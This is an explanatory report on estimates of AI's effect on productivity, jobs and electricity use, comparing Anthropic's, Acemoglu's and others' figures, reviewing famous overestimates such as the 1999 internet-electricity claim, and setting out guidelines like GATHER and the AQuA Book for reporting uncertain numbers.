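In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, AI reduced the time per task by about 80% on average. The company matched the conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, weighted each task by its share of US wages, and assumed no time savings for tasks missing from the sample. The productivity estimate also assumes that every US employer adopts AI for these tasks within ten years and that the models do not improve.

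Anthropic measured each gain as the logarithm of the ratio between the two times, so finishing five times as fast counts as ln 5, or 1.61. Ten years of extra growth at 1.8% add up to about 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 shows that the affected tasks make up roughly 11% of wages. The three calculations can then go side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 30% | about 11% |
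| Labour saving on that work | 0.27 | 0.40 | about 1.61 (logarithm) |
| Labour's share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| TFP gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 1.1 |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is large mainly because they assume that AI affects more work, and Anthropic's mainly because it assumes that AI saves far more time on each task. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, puts Anthropic's estimate at roughly 16 times Acemoglu's. That ratio is right for TFP, but the range the post gives for Anthropic, 0.7 to 1.8 points, is for labour productivity and so isn't comparable with Acemoglu's TFP figure of 0.06.

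In January, Anthropic (2026) lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations on its website and 1.0 for use through its programming interface, which is mostly by businesses. It did this by multiplying each task's time saving by the share of attempts that succeeded. This treats a failed attempt as saving no time, so the estimates would be lower still if failed attempts waste the user's time.

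The second reduction accounts for bottlenecks. Suppose a worker spends four hours a day on reports and four in meetings, and AI makes the reports five times as fast. The same work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so output per hour rises by a factor of 1.67. Anthropic's original formula gives √5, or 2.24. It assumes that the worker still spends four hours writing and produces five times as many reports, and that the extra reports are worth having without more meetings.

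Anthropic's full report handles this with an *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A job's speed-up is

(Σ w × s<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where *w* is each task's share of working time and *s* is its speed-up. As σ approaches 1, the formula gives the original 2.24. At σ = 0.5 it gives 1.67, the same as counting the hours saved. Across the economy, σ = 0.5 lowers the 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Adjusting for failures as well gives 0.8 for the website and 0.6 for the programming interface, which convert to 0.4–0.5 points of TFP.

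Anthropic's estimate is well within the range of the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, whose main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of annual growth in total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity. *Miracle or Myth?* also uses task-level gains, but multiplies them by likely adoption rates instead of assuming that everyone adopts. The agreement is therefore partly luck, because adjusting Anthropic's figures for adoption in the same way would lower them.

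The cut-off for counting a task affects the estimate more than either reduction. In its sample of a million conversations, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Lowering the cut-off to 15 would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points. Anthropic chose 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, so the second 1.8 doesn't confirm the first. Fifteen appearances in a million conversations show that a few people tried a task, but they are poor evidence that a whole occupation could do it five times as fast.

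### How good the task-level inputs are

Acemoglu's 27% labour saving is an average of results from two studies that used different units. Noy and Zhang found a 40% reduction in time, which is equivalent to 67% more output per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 14% increase in output per hour, which is equivalent to 12% less time. Converting both to time saved gives an average of 26%, so the mismatch barely affects Acemoglu's figure. The choice of unit matters more for the study of programmers by Peng and colleagues, where a 55.8% time saving means that output per hour more than doubled.

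The studies also differ in realism. Peng et al. and Noy and Zhang timed people on short, self-contained assignments. Acemoglu left out the programming result because, according to Aghion and Bunel, its task was too narrowly defined. The customer-service figure comes from a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, so it covers real work, including the time staff spent deciding whether to use a suggestion. Aghion and Bunel read the gain there as 14% in the first month and about 25% later. An analyst can defend either number, depending on whether a ten-year forecast should include learning.

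A field study describes one firm and one job. If a worker finishes a report an hour early, output rises only if the worker spends that hour on something else useful. If the worker spends it checking the AI's work, no time has been saved.

Self-reports are the least reliable evidence. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools on their own projects, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial used early 2025 tools, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current ones. The programmers' misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because people who do a task with AI rarely see how long it would have taken without it.

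Anthropic's inputs come from its model Claude instead of from workers. Claude estimated how long each task takes with and without AI, what share of a job the task takes up, and whether its own attempt at the task had succeeded. To test the time estimates, Anthropic had Claude estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although the developers knew the code and Claude saw only a title and description.

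This is a respectable result, but the correlation measures only whether Claude puts tasks in the right order. It would be the same if every estimate were twice too long, and Anthropic notes that Claude was more prone to overestimate. Suppose Claude judges that a task takes 90 minutes alone and 18 with AI, a saving of 80%. If the task actually takes 60 minutes alone, the logarithmic gain is a quarter smaller. If the 90 minutes is right but the user spends another 18 minutes checking the answer after closing the chat, the gain is 43% smaller, which alone would lower 1.8 points to about 1.0. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see such work, and that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings of 14% to 56%.

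The company also sells the product it is rating. To its credit, it has published the adjustments that lower its estimate, but an outside team with time records from ordinary offices would be a better source for the most influential input.

### New products and faster research

The equation covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Aghion and Bunel's main objection is that AI can also help produce ideas. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. Automating existing tasks raises productivity growth only temporarily, whereas faster research could raise it for as long as the research stays faster. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. In their example, the light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial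 open question.

Even a small effect of AI on research could outweigh all the gains in Acemoglu's equation. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year and AI raises that to 1.2%, after ten years TFP is 2% higher than it would have been without AI, nearly three times his total. The 0.2-point increase is hypothetical, and no study provides a reliable figure.

Acemoglu accepts that such effects are possible but doubts that they will be large within ten years, because discoveries take time to become products. Aghion and Bunel agree that someone still has to test millions of proposed materials in a laboratory. Acemoglu also argues that some new tasks, such as AI-designed manipulation, could add to GDP while making people worse off. He thinks his 0.7% estimate may be too high even for existing tasks, because the early studies covered easy tasks with a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks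 lowered his April 2024 estimate to less than 0.55%.

His ten-year limit is a reasonable basis for excluding slow effects, but a less convincing one for keeping the inputs fixed. The measurements he used describe tools from 2023 or earlier. As models take on longer and harder work, the share of tasks affected and the saving on each one can change well within the decade. His result is best read as an estimate of the effect of spreading those early tools through the economy.

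The theorem is also less reliable when gains are large. An estimate can either count the hours saved or assume that people do more of a task when it becomes cheaper. This choice changes the estimate by a factor of two for Anthropic's 80% savings, but hardly matters for Acemoglu's small savings.

### What has shown up by the end of 2026

US productivity has grown faster recently, but not by enough to tell the estimates apart. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has risen by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the business cycle before that and 2.2% since 1947.

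The 0.8-point acceleration is about as large as the predicted effect of AI in several of the estimates. But the period begins three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, and the bureau attributes none of the growth to AI. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

Revisions to productivity statistics are larger than some of the predicted effects of AI. The first estimate of productivity growth over the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the current one. The effect Acemoglu predicts is about 0.1 points a year in labour productivity, so these statistics could never confirm or refute it. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points is large enough that the effect should eventually be visible. Its absence so far is weak evidence against the estimate, because Anthropic assumed that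 adoption would take ten years, and the gains could come late.

The same release reports that labour's share of output, an input to the estimate, was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau uses its own definition of the share, but using 0.527 instead of 0.64 would lower Anthropic's original TFP figure from about 1.15 to 0.95.

Evidence from firms is mixed. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but relatively more layoffs at large companies that have adopted it and a greater effect on people early in their careers. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying its users about how AI is changing their work, and it published the first results in June (Anthropic, 2026). The survey can reveal effects that chat records miss, but it relies on self-reports and excludes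 people who don't use Claude.

### Jobs exposed, jobs lost and layoffs blamed on AI

Exposure figures are large because they count any job that AI could affect. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* reports the International Monetary Fund's estimate of almost 40% of jobs worldwide. Frey and Osborne's much-quoted figure of 47% for the United States also measures what technology could do. Anthropic found in January 2026 that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

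A count of tasks can be misleading even as a measure of exposure. Claude covers only two of data-entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, typing in data from documents, takes up most of their day. It covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

To get from exposure to jobs, an analyst needs to know how much more customers will buy:

change in employment = (1 + growth in output) ÷ (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

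If AI makes workers 10% more productive and lower prices raise sales by 4%, employment falls by 5.5%, but if sales rise by 10%, employment doesn't change. Exposure studies don't report the productivity gain or the change in sales.

A third quantity is layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. CFi.CN reports that US employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up 160% on the year before. Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The cuts attributed to AI are 21% of the total, but only about 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls.

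The monthly figures are erratic. AI-related cuts in November came to 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure. Procter & Gamble may explain much of the jump. It announced that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Consumer-goods makers announced more cuts than any other industry, and Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had more than any other state. If so, the November count includes jobs that will not be eliminated for years.

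Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November, but that was the number of cuts they had announced. Payrolls fell by 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), a net figure that offsets job losses with hires.

Employers can overstate or understate AI's role when they explain job cuts. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. A count of job cuts attributed to AI also leaves out graduates who weren't hired because existing staff now use AI, and it doesn't subtract the jobs that AI creates.

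### Data-centre investment in GDP

Spending on data centres raises GDP before anyone becomes more productive, but by less than the amount spent. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a US company building data centres spends $60 billion on imported servers and $40 billion on American construction, equipment and installation. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so GDP rises by $40 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes servers that another country produced, so the imports don't reduce GDP.

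The amount to subtract for imported equipment is its value at the border, which can be lower than the price the data centre paid. If an American chip designer has a server made abroad for $2 million and sells it at home for $3 million, the other $1 million is American output. Subtracting the whole $3 million would understate the contribution to GDP.

Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. If the company spent $70 billion last year and $100 billion this year, with the same 60% going on imports, its investment rises by $30 billion but its contribution to GDP rises by only $12 billion. In a $30 trillion economy, that adds 0.04 percentage points to growth, rather than the 0.1 points implied by the full $30 billion. If spending stays at $100 billion the year after, it adds nothing to growth.

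Even the $12 billion isn't necessarily a net gain from AI, because some of the builders and electricians would otherwise have worked on something else. An analyst also can't simply add the investment to an estimate such as Anthropic's 1.8 points. The conversion from TFP to labour productivity already assumes that firms buy more equipment, so adding the investment would count the output from that equipment twice.

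## Estimates that proved badly wrong

Some of the most widely repeated totals about computing and AI have been wrong by a factor of five or more. The cause was usually an input that was several times too high, a trend that changed, or readers applying the figure to something it didn't describe, and rarely a mistake in the arithmetic.

### Half the grid for the internet

In May 1999 *Forbes* published Peter Huber and Mark Mills's article "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints it with the emails and letters that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that making and running all computers and chips used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

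The 8% came from a bottom-up model with categories such as home PCs, office PCs and routers, which direct internet traffic. Mills assumed that a PC with its peripherals draws 1,000 watts. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) gives 200 watts as a reasonable figure. Mills also assumed 1,000 watts for every router, although measurements showed that the vast majority drew 40 watts or less.

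In a December 1999 memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced these and other inputs, which reduced the estimate of the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that using and manufacturing all office, telecommunications and network equipment took about 3% of US electricity, compared with Mills's estimate of 13%.

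Koomey and colleagues could find no detailed model behind the 50% forecast. They compared it with the official forecast of total US electricity use. For computing to reach half of that total by 2010, all other uses would have had to shrink by about a third while the number of households grew by 12%.

US data centres used almost 2% of the country's electricity in 2008, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. Koomey's 3% is a better comparison for Huber and Mills's forecast because it covers a set of uses closer to theirs, which also included PCs, networks and chip factories. The forecast was about 17 times too high if the share was still 3% in 2009, and eight times too high if the share had doubled.

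Mills defended his numbers before Congress in February 2000. He said official statistics put over 300 terawatt-hours of commercial electricity use in a category called "other", which he thought included much of the internet's equipment. Koomey replied that nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction. He added that growth in US electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year to 2.1% after 1995, just as internet use took off. The slowdown is weaker evidence than the measurements of PCs and routers, because growth in other uses of electricity could have slowed at the same time.

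By then the figures had spread widely. The journalist Robert Bryce reported that George W. Bush used the 8% figure in a campaign speech in Michigan. Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three editorials and five investment-bank reports that repeated the numbers with little or no sign that they were disputed. One large generator manufacturer considered changing its strategy. *USA Today* corrected its story after two months, but *Newsweek* still gave a figure of 15% in 2002. In 2001 two publications credited the estimates to the Energy Information Administration, whose head had told Congress a year earlier that Mills's figure was much too high.

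### Data traffic as a proxy for electricity

In 2015, Andrae and Edler projected the electricity use of the world's data centres, using data traffic as a proxy. They started from about 196 terawatt-hours in 2010 and assumed, based on Cisco's forecasts, that data-centre traffic would grow by roughly 25% a year. They also assumed that the electricity needed per unit of traffic would fall each year by 15% in the best case, 10% in the expected case and 5% in the worst case. After 2022 they used 5% in all three cases because they expected progress in chips to slow.

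| Scenario | 2020 (terawatt-hours) | 2030 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 345 | 1,137 |
| Expected | 660 | 2,967 |
| Worst | 1,200 | 7,993 |

Later estimates for 2020 are around 200 terawatt-hours, so the worst case was six times too high and the best case was 1.7 times too high. When traffic grows by 25% a year, electricity use stays level only if efficiency improves by 20% a year, and none of the scenarios allowed for that. Andrae and Edler warned that costs might prevent the worst case. They expected the outcome to lie between the best and expected cases, or about 500 terawatt-hours in 2020. That figure is a fairer test of their work, but it was still two and a half times too high.

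Andrae later cut his expected figure for 2030 from 2,967 terawatt-hours to 974. That is close to the 945 in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, though partly by luck, because much of the IEA's projected growth comes from an AI boom that began after his revision. If the IEA is right, the 2015 best case for 2030 was only about 20% too high.

The revision has not replaced the original. Kamiya and Coroamă report that by February 2025 other publications had cited the 2015 paper nearly 1,500 times, and a 2018 *Nature* news feature that included its results over 1,000 times. Some of those citations are critical, so the counts overstate how many people believed the numbers. The Shift Project also adapted the model in 2019, before it separately confused bits with bytes. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, Andrae himself considers the old figures too high.

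The error has grown as people have repeated the estimate. Data Center Dynamics reports that some people in the industry say data centres are on track to use 51% of the world's electricity by 2030. In the 2015 paper, 51% is the worst case for all communication technology, including televisions, phones, networks and the manufacture of the equipment. The worst case for data centres alone is about 13%.

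### Five cars

Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 how much carbon dioxide researchers emit when they develop language models. One of their cases was a neural architecture search, in which a program trains and compares many designs to find a good one. Google had carried out the search but had not published its energy use, so they took the computing time from Google's paper and assumed a typical server in an average US data centre:

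1.515 kilowatts × 274,120 hours × 1.58 for the building ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours

At the average emissions rate of US electricity, that comes to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, which makes the original estimate 88 times too high. A factor of about 19 arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training, whereas Google had tested its designs on a small-scale version of the task. The remaining factor of just under five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. Outsiders could hardly have known how efficient these were, and only Google could check either factor against its own records.

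Readers made a different mistake, taking the figure as typical of all AI training. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, trace this to a widely shared tweet of the table containing the "five cars" estimate, which *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* then covered. The 2019 paper that gave the estimate also reports a training run that emitted 11.8 kilograms, about 1/24,000 of the 284 tonnes. The larger figure is for a search for a model design, which developers rarely run because others can reuse the result. Nine of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues checked for the 3 watt-hour claim about ChatGPT also repeated the comparison with five cars.

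The largest training runs have since exceeded the "five cars" figure. Google reports 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, over four times that figure, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, over 40 times. Although the estimate was far too high for the search it described, applying it to a large model today would probably understate emissions by a wide margin.

### 47% of jobs

The claim that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation comes from Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge, from task descriptions, whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted occupations above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

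This method assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) instead used a survey of what individual workers do. The 2013 paper gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, for example, but only 24% of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Scoring individual jobs by their tasks lowered the share of US jobs at high risk of automation to 9%.

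The 9% is a rival estimate, not an observed outcome, and it isn't independent, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and recalculated how these relate to workers' tasks. The 70% cut-off also exaggerates the difference. If everyone in an occupation scores 75%, they all count as high risk, but if their scores are spread evenly between 50% and 80%, only a third do. Frey and Osborne object that in the later study a worker's education affects the score, even though a self-driving lorry would replace a driver with a doctorate as easily as one without.

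US payrolls have grown from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to roughly 160 million. The mass unemployment that many readers took the 47% to predict has therefore not happened, but this doesn't test the estimate, because new jobs can replace automated ones. Results for individual occupations are mixed. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a probability of 79% and telemarketers 99%. According to US government surveys, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million between 2013 and 2023, while the number of telemarketers fell by more than half.

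The 2013 paper says it does not try to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated. It describes what technology could do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne have since repeated that they measured exposure and did not predict the end of work. The text supports their defence, but a probability attached to a rough date is easy to read as a forecast, and more than 10,000 publications have cited the paper.

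### A projection that was too low

Masanet and colleagues wrote *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* partly to correct projections like Andrae and Edler's. Koomey, one of the team, explains in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020) that data centres' electricity use barely rose between 2010 and 2018, while the number of computing tasks running on their servers grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

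The team projected that data centres worldwide would use 209.6 terawatt-hours in 2023, an increase of 2% in five years, assuming that current trends continued. That was too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 compared with Kamiya and Coroamă's figure of 300 to 380 terawatt-hours. Mytton reports in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that data centres in the United States alone used an estimated 176 terawatt-hours that year, which is 84% of the projected world total.

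Generative AI can't account for all of the gap. The projection fell short by 90 to 170 terawatt-hours, while published estimates of AI's total use in 2023 are only 10 to 50 terawatt-hours. Efficiency gains elsewhere must have slowed, or the starting point was too low. Hintemann and Hinterholzer had already put data centres' use at 350 terawatt-hours in 2017. If they were right, Masanet and colleagues erred in their count for 2018 rather than in their forecast.

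This error is smaller than the others and came from a careful study, but it could still have done harm. A grid operator who relied on the projection in 2020 would have planned for almost no growth just before the total rose by half or more.

### Whether the famous failures are typical

Four of these five estimates were too high, but we can't conclude that most estimates are, because people remember failures that were alarming and widely reported. Suppose that out of 200 published estimates, 20 are at least three times too high and 20 are at least three times too low. If half of the high ones become famous but only a tenth of the low ones do, the well-known failures will be ten overestimates and two underestimates, even though the estimates as a whole had no bias.

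Some failed estimates also stay famous because people use them as warnings. NASEO, the association of US state energy officials, still included the 1999 forecast in its slides in 2026, under the remark that "we haven't been great at forecasting".

Alarming numbers probably spread further than reassuring ones. Koomey and colleagues attribute the spread of the 1999 figures to a plausible story and a high-profile electricity crisis in California. But reassuring numbers can also spread. Journalists and researchers repeated the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10%, which Luccioni and colleagues trace to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group. The firm based the figure on its experience with clients and didn't publish the underlying calculation.

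No systematic study seems to have checked published totals for AI or data centres against later evidence. Mytton and Ashtine compiled the closest thing to a full list, with 258 estimates, but chose not to judge which were more accurate. Their list includes a 2007 Berkeley Lab report to Congress, a 2010 extrapolation by Vereecken and colleagues, and a 2017 projection by the International Energy Agency, none of which is notorious. The table compares these three and four others with later estimates.

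| Projection | Method | Target | Projected (terawatt-hours) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2007, current trends | Bottom-up | US, 2011 | 107 | 67–86 (for 2010) |
| Vereecken and colleagues, 2010 | Extrapolation | World, 2020 | 993 | about 200 |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015, expected case | Extrapolation | World, 2020 | 660 | about 200 |
| International Energy Agency, 2017 | Bottom-up | World, 2020 | 200 | about 200 |
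| Shift Project, 2019, expected case | Extrapolation | World, 2023 | 1,242 | 300–380 |
| Andrae, 2019 | Extrapolation | World, 2023 | 287 | 300–380 |
| Masanet and colleagues, 2020 | Bottom-up | World, 2023 | 210 | 300–380 |

Four of the seven estimates were too high, two were too low and one was about right. The three largest errors were all overestimates from extrapolation, which fits the low grades that Kamiya and Coroamă gave this method. But Andrae's 2019 extrapolation came closer for 2023 than the bottom-up study did. This is less impressive because he published several projections that year, including one of 8,253 terawatt-hours for 2030.

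Seven projections are too few to measure a bias, and they aren't a random sample. The later estimates are also uncertain. The figure of about 200 for 2020 comes partly from Masanet and colleagues, and the agency has used an earlier version of their model, so the agency's apparent success may partly reflect shared methods.

Research on energy forecasts in general gives some evidence that overestimates are common. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared 1970s forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with actual use, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The forecasters did not foresee how much less energy the economy would need after the oil crises, so this result too may reflect one period more than forecasting in general.

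Kamiya and Coroamă observe that the lower estimates were closer to the truth in both 1999 and 2015. An analyst who therefore always chose the lowest careful projection would have chosen Masanet and colleagues' 210 terawatt-hours for 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă don't apply that rule, and they expect AI to drive rapid growth. A larger test will be possible after 2030, for which Mytton and Ashtine's collection has projections from 146 to 8,253 terawatt-hours.

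## Good practice for numbers that decisions rest on

A range is too wide only if different values within it would lead to different decisions. Before refining an estimate, the analyst should therefore find the value at which the decision would change and check whether the range includes that value.

### The break-even point

Suppose a government is considering a requirement to report AI incidents. In this invented example, the requirement would cost $10 million a year and prevent 10% of incidents, each of which causes $50,000 of harm.

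yearly benefit = incidents × 10% × $50,000 = incidents × $5,000

break-even point = $10 million ÷ $5,000 = 2,000 incidents a year

If the estimate is 5,000 to 80,000 incidents a year, the annual benefit is between $25 million and $400 million. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, but the duty is worth adopting anywhere in it because the benefit always exceeds the $10 million annual cost. A range of 500 to 8,000 incidents is just as wide in relative terms but doesn't settle the choice, because the duty could lose $7.5 million a year or gain $30 million.

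The higher range settles the choice only if the other two inputs are roughly right. With 5,000 incidents, the duty must prevent at least 4% of them to break even. That share may be harder to defend than the count, because it depends on what would have happened without the duty.

### What further information is worth

Suppose the range of 500 to 8,000 is a 90% interval and the distribution is log-normal. The median is then 2,000, so the duty is as likely to lose money as to gain it. But the mean is about 2,850, which gives an expected net gain of $4.3 million a year. A government that cannot learn more and cares only about the expected result should adopt the duty.

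If the government could learn the true number first, it would adopt the duty only above 2,000 incidents, and the expected gain would rise to $6.4 million. The difference, just over $2 million a year, is the *expected value of perfect information*. It is the most that any study of the number of incidents could be worth. A Monte Carlo simulation gives the same figure:

1. In each run, calculate the net gain from adopting the duty, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
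2. Average these results over all the runs.
3. Subtract the average net gain from always adopting the duty, or zero if that average is negative.

A survey that narrowed the number to within a factor of 2 either way would be worth about $1.7 million a year, four-fifths of the value of perfect information. For the range of 5,000 to 80,000, even perfect information would be worth less than $10,000 a year, because the chance that the true number is below 2,000 is only about 0.3%. The money would be better spent finding out how many incidents the duty prevents.

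### What established guidelines require

Global health agencies also publish totals that nobody has measured. *Improving reporting of health estimates* (Stevens, Hogan and Boerma, 2016) reports that for more than half of 35 health indicators, data existed for less than 75% of countries. Agencies fill such gaps with statistical models, so readers may not be able to tell whether a new figure reflects a change in people's health or in the model.

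The World Health Organization therefore convened a group that wrote an 18-item checklist, known as GATHER (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*). It asks researchers to:

- define the quantity, population and period
- state the rules for including data, and any exceptions
- supply the inputs in a usable format, such as a spreadsheet instead of a PDF
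- give the formulas and say how to get the code
- say which sources of uncertainty the range covers and which it omits
- explain why an estimate differs from the previous version

Stevens and colleagues stress that following the checklist doesn't make a study good. It gives an informed reader the means to judge.

The British government's rules followed an expensive failure in 2012, when the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed, partly because faulty models had given bidders incorrect information. A review led to guidance in 2015, and the current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It says that someone independent of the analyst must check every analysis, with more effort where an error would do more damage. Analysts should log each assumption with its effect, its reliability and the name of whoever approved it. They may also set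 a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the result. The official who commissions the work should say, if possible, how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision, which amounts to asking for the break-even point before the analysis starts.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has rules on how precisely to state a finding. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors choose from five forms depending on the evidence. From least to most precise, these are the direction of an effect, an order of magnitude, a range, a range with a probability, and a full distribution. Authors rate confidence in words, based on the quality and agreement of the evidence, and use fixed terms for probabilities, such as "likely" for at least 66%. They must also give a "traceable account" of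 how they reached each judgement. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion.

Sensitivity auditing examines the choices behind a calculation as well as the calculation itself. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven rules, which include looking for unstated assumptions, checking whether a model serves mainly to impress, and asking whether it answers the right question. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) adds that modellers should identify who would lose from a policy and make sure the debate includes their concerns.

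A Dutch public health institute calculated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands, assuming the link is causal. Auditors found 35 assumptions in the calculation, and a workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by influence on the result. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. The most problematic ones were hidden in figures the institute had taken from other fields, so checking its arithmetic would not have exposed them.

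Saltelli and colleagues also want analysts to vary all the inputs together, because changing one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In the reporting example, halving either the share of incidents prevented or the harm per incident raises the break-even point to 4,000, still below the range of 5,000 to 80,000. Halving both raises it to 8,000, which is inside the range, so the choice is no longer settled.

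### Whether the rules work

There is little evidence that these rules improve estimates. *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER* (Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) scored 212 studies published between 2010 and 2015 against the GATHER checklist. On average, the studies reported 47% of the items. About 73% of the studies gave a numerical measure of uncertainty, but only 19% listed the sources of uncertainty considered, and under 3% included instructions for getting the code. The review shows that reporting was incomplete before the checklist existed, but it can't show whether the checklist improved reporting.

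After Britain's guidance took effect, a government working group found that every department had improved its checks on models, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022). But the auditors found no public information on 45 of the 75 important models they sampled, and described uncertainty analysis as "often a peripheral activity". In 12 case studies, departments generally presented best estimates with little detailed analysis of uncertainty. Other reforms in the same period may have contributed to the improvement, so it is unclear how much of it was due to the guidance.

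Independent checking has the most direct support. While auditing one department's accounts for 2020–21, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected the errors before publication. This case shows that outside checkers can catch large mistakes, but not how often they do. Evidence that feedback makes experts less overconfident also supports tracking how accurate past estimates were.

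### A record for AI estimates

Together, these guidelines suggest ten steps for an aggregate AI estimate. The table shows the steps applied to the toy estimate of chatbot electricity use, as if that estimate were for 2025.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Define the quantity | Electricity that data centres worldwide used to answer text queries to chatbots in 2025 |
| Publish the equation and inputs | Queries per day (0.5 to 2 billion) × watt-hours per query (0.1 to 1) × 365 |
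| Trace the sources | Both ranges are assumptions, not measurements |
| State the boundary | Includes servers and cooling; excludes training, images, video and AI inside other products |
| Give a range and its meaning | 0.03 to 0.4 terawatt-hours, a 90% interval if both input ranges are sound and independent |
| Name the input that matters most | Energy per query, with 73% of the variance |
| Check by a second method | Not done; could multiply the number of chips serving chatbots by their average power and hours |
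| Date the figure | Made in December 2026; review by December 2027 |
| Log revisions | First version; later entries give the old total, the new total and the reason |
| Score it | Compare with metered totals if operators publish them |

The third row shows that this estimate should not be used to decide whether to build a power station. A record like this takes an hour to write for a simple calculation and much longer for a large model, but Epoch AI, for example, already publishes the code and input ranges behind its chip estimates.

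Analysts most often go wrong when explaining what a range means. Lo Piano and colleagues criticise the PISA tests, which compare 15-year-olds' skills across countries, because the organisers report only the standard error of each country's score. The standard error leaves out the effect of excluding some pupils, which could move a country's rank by more than the published error suggests. The range of 300 to 380 terawatt-hours for the world's data centres similarly leaves out the uncertainty in the largest companies' electricity use.

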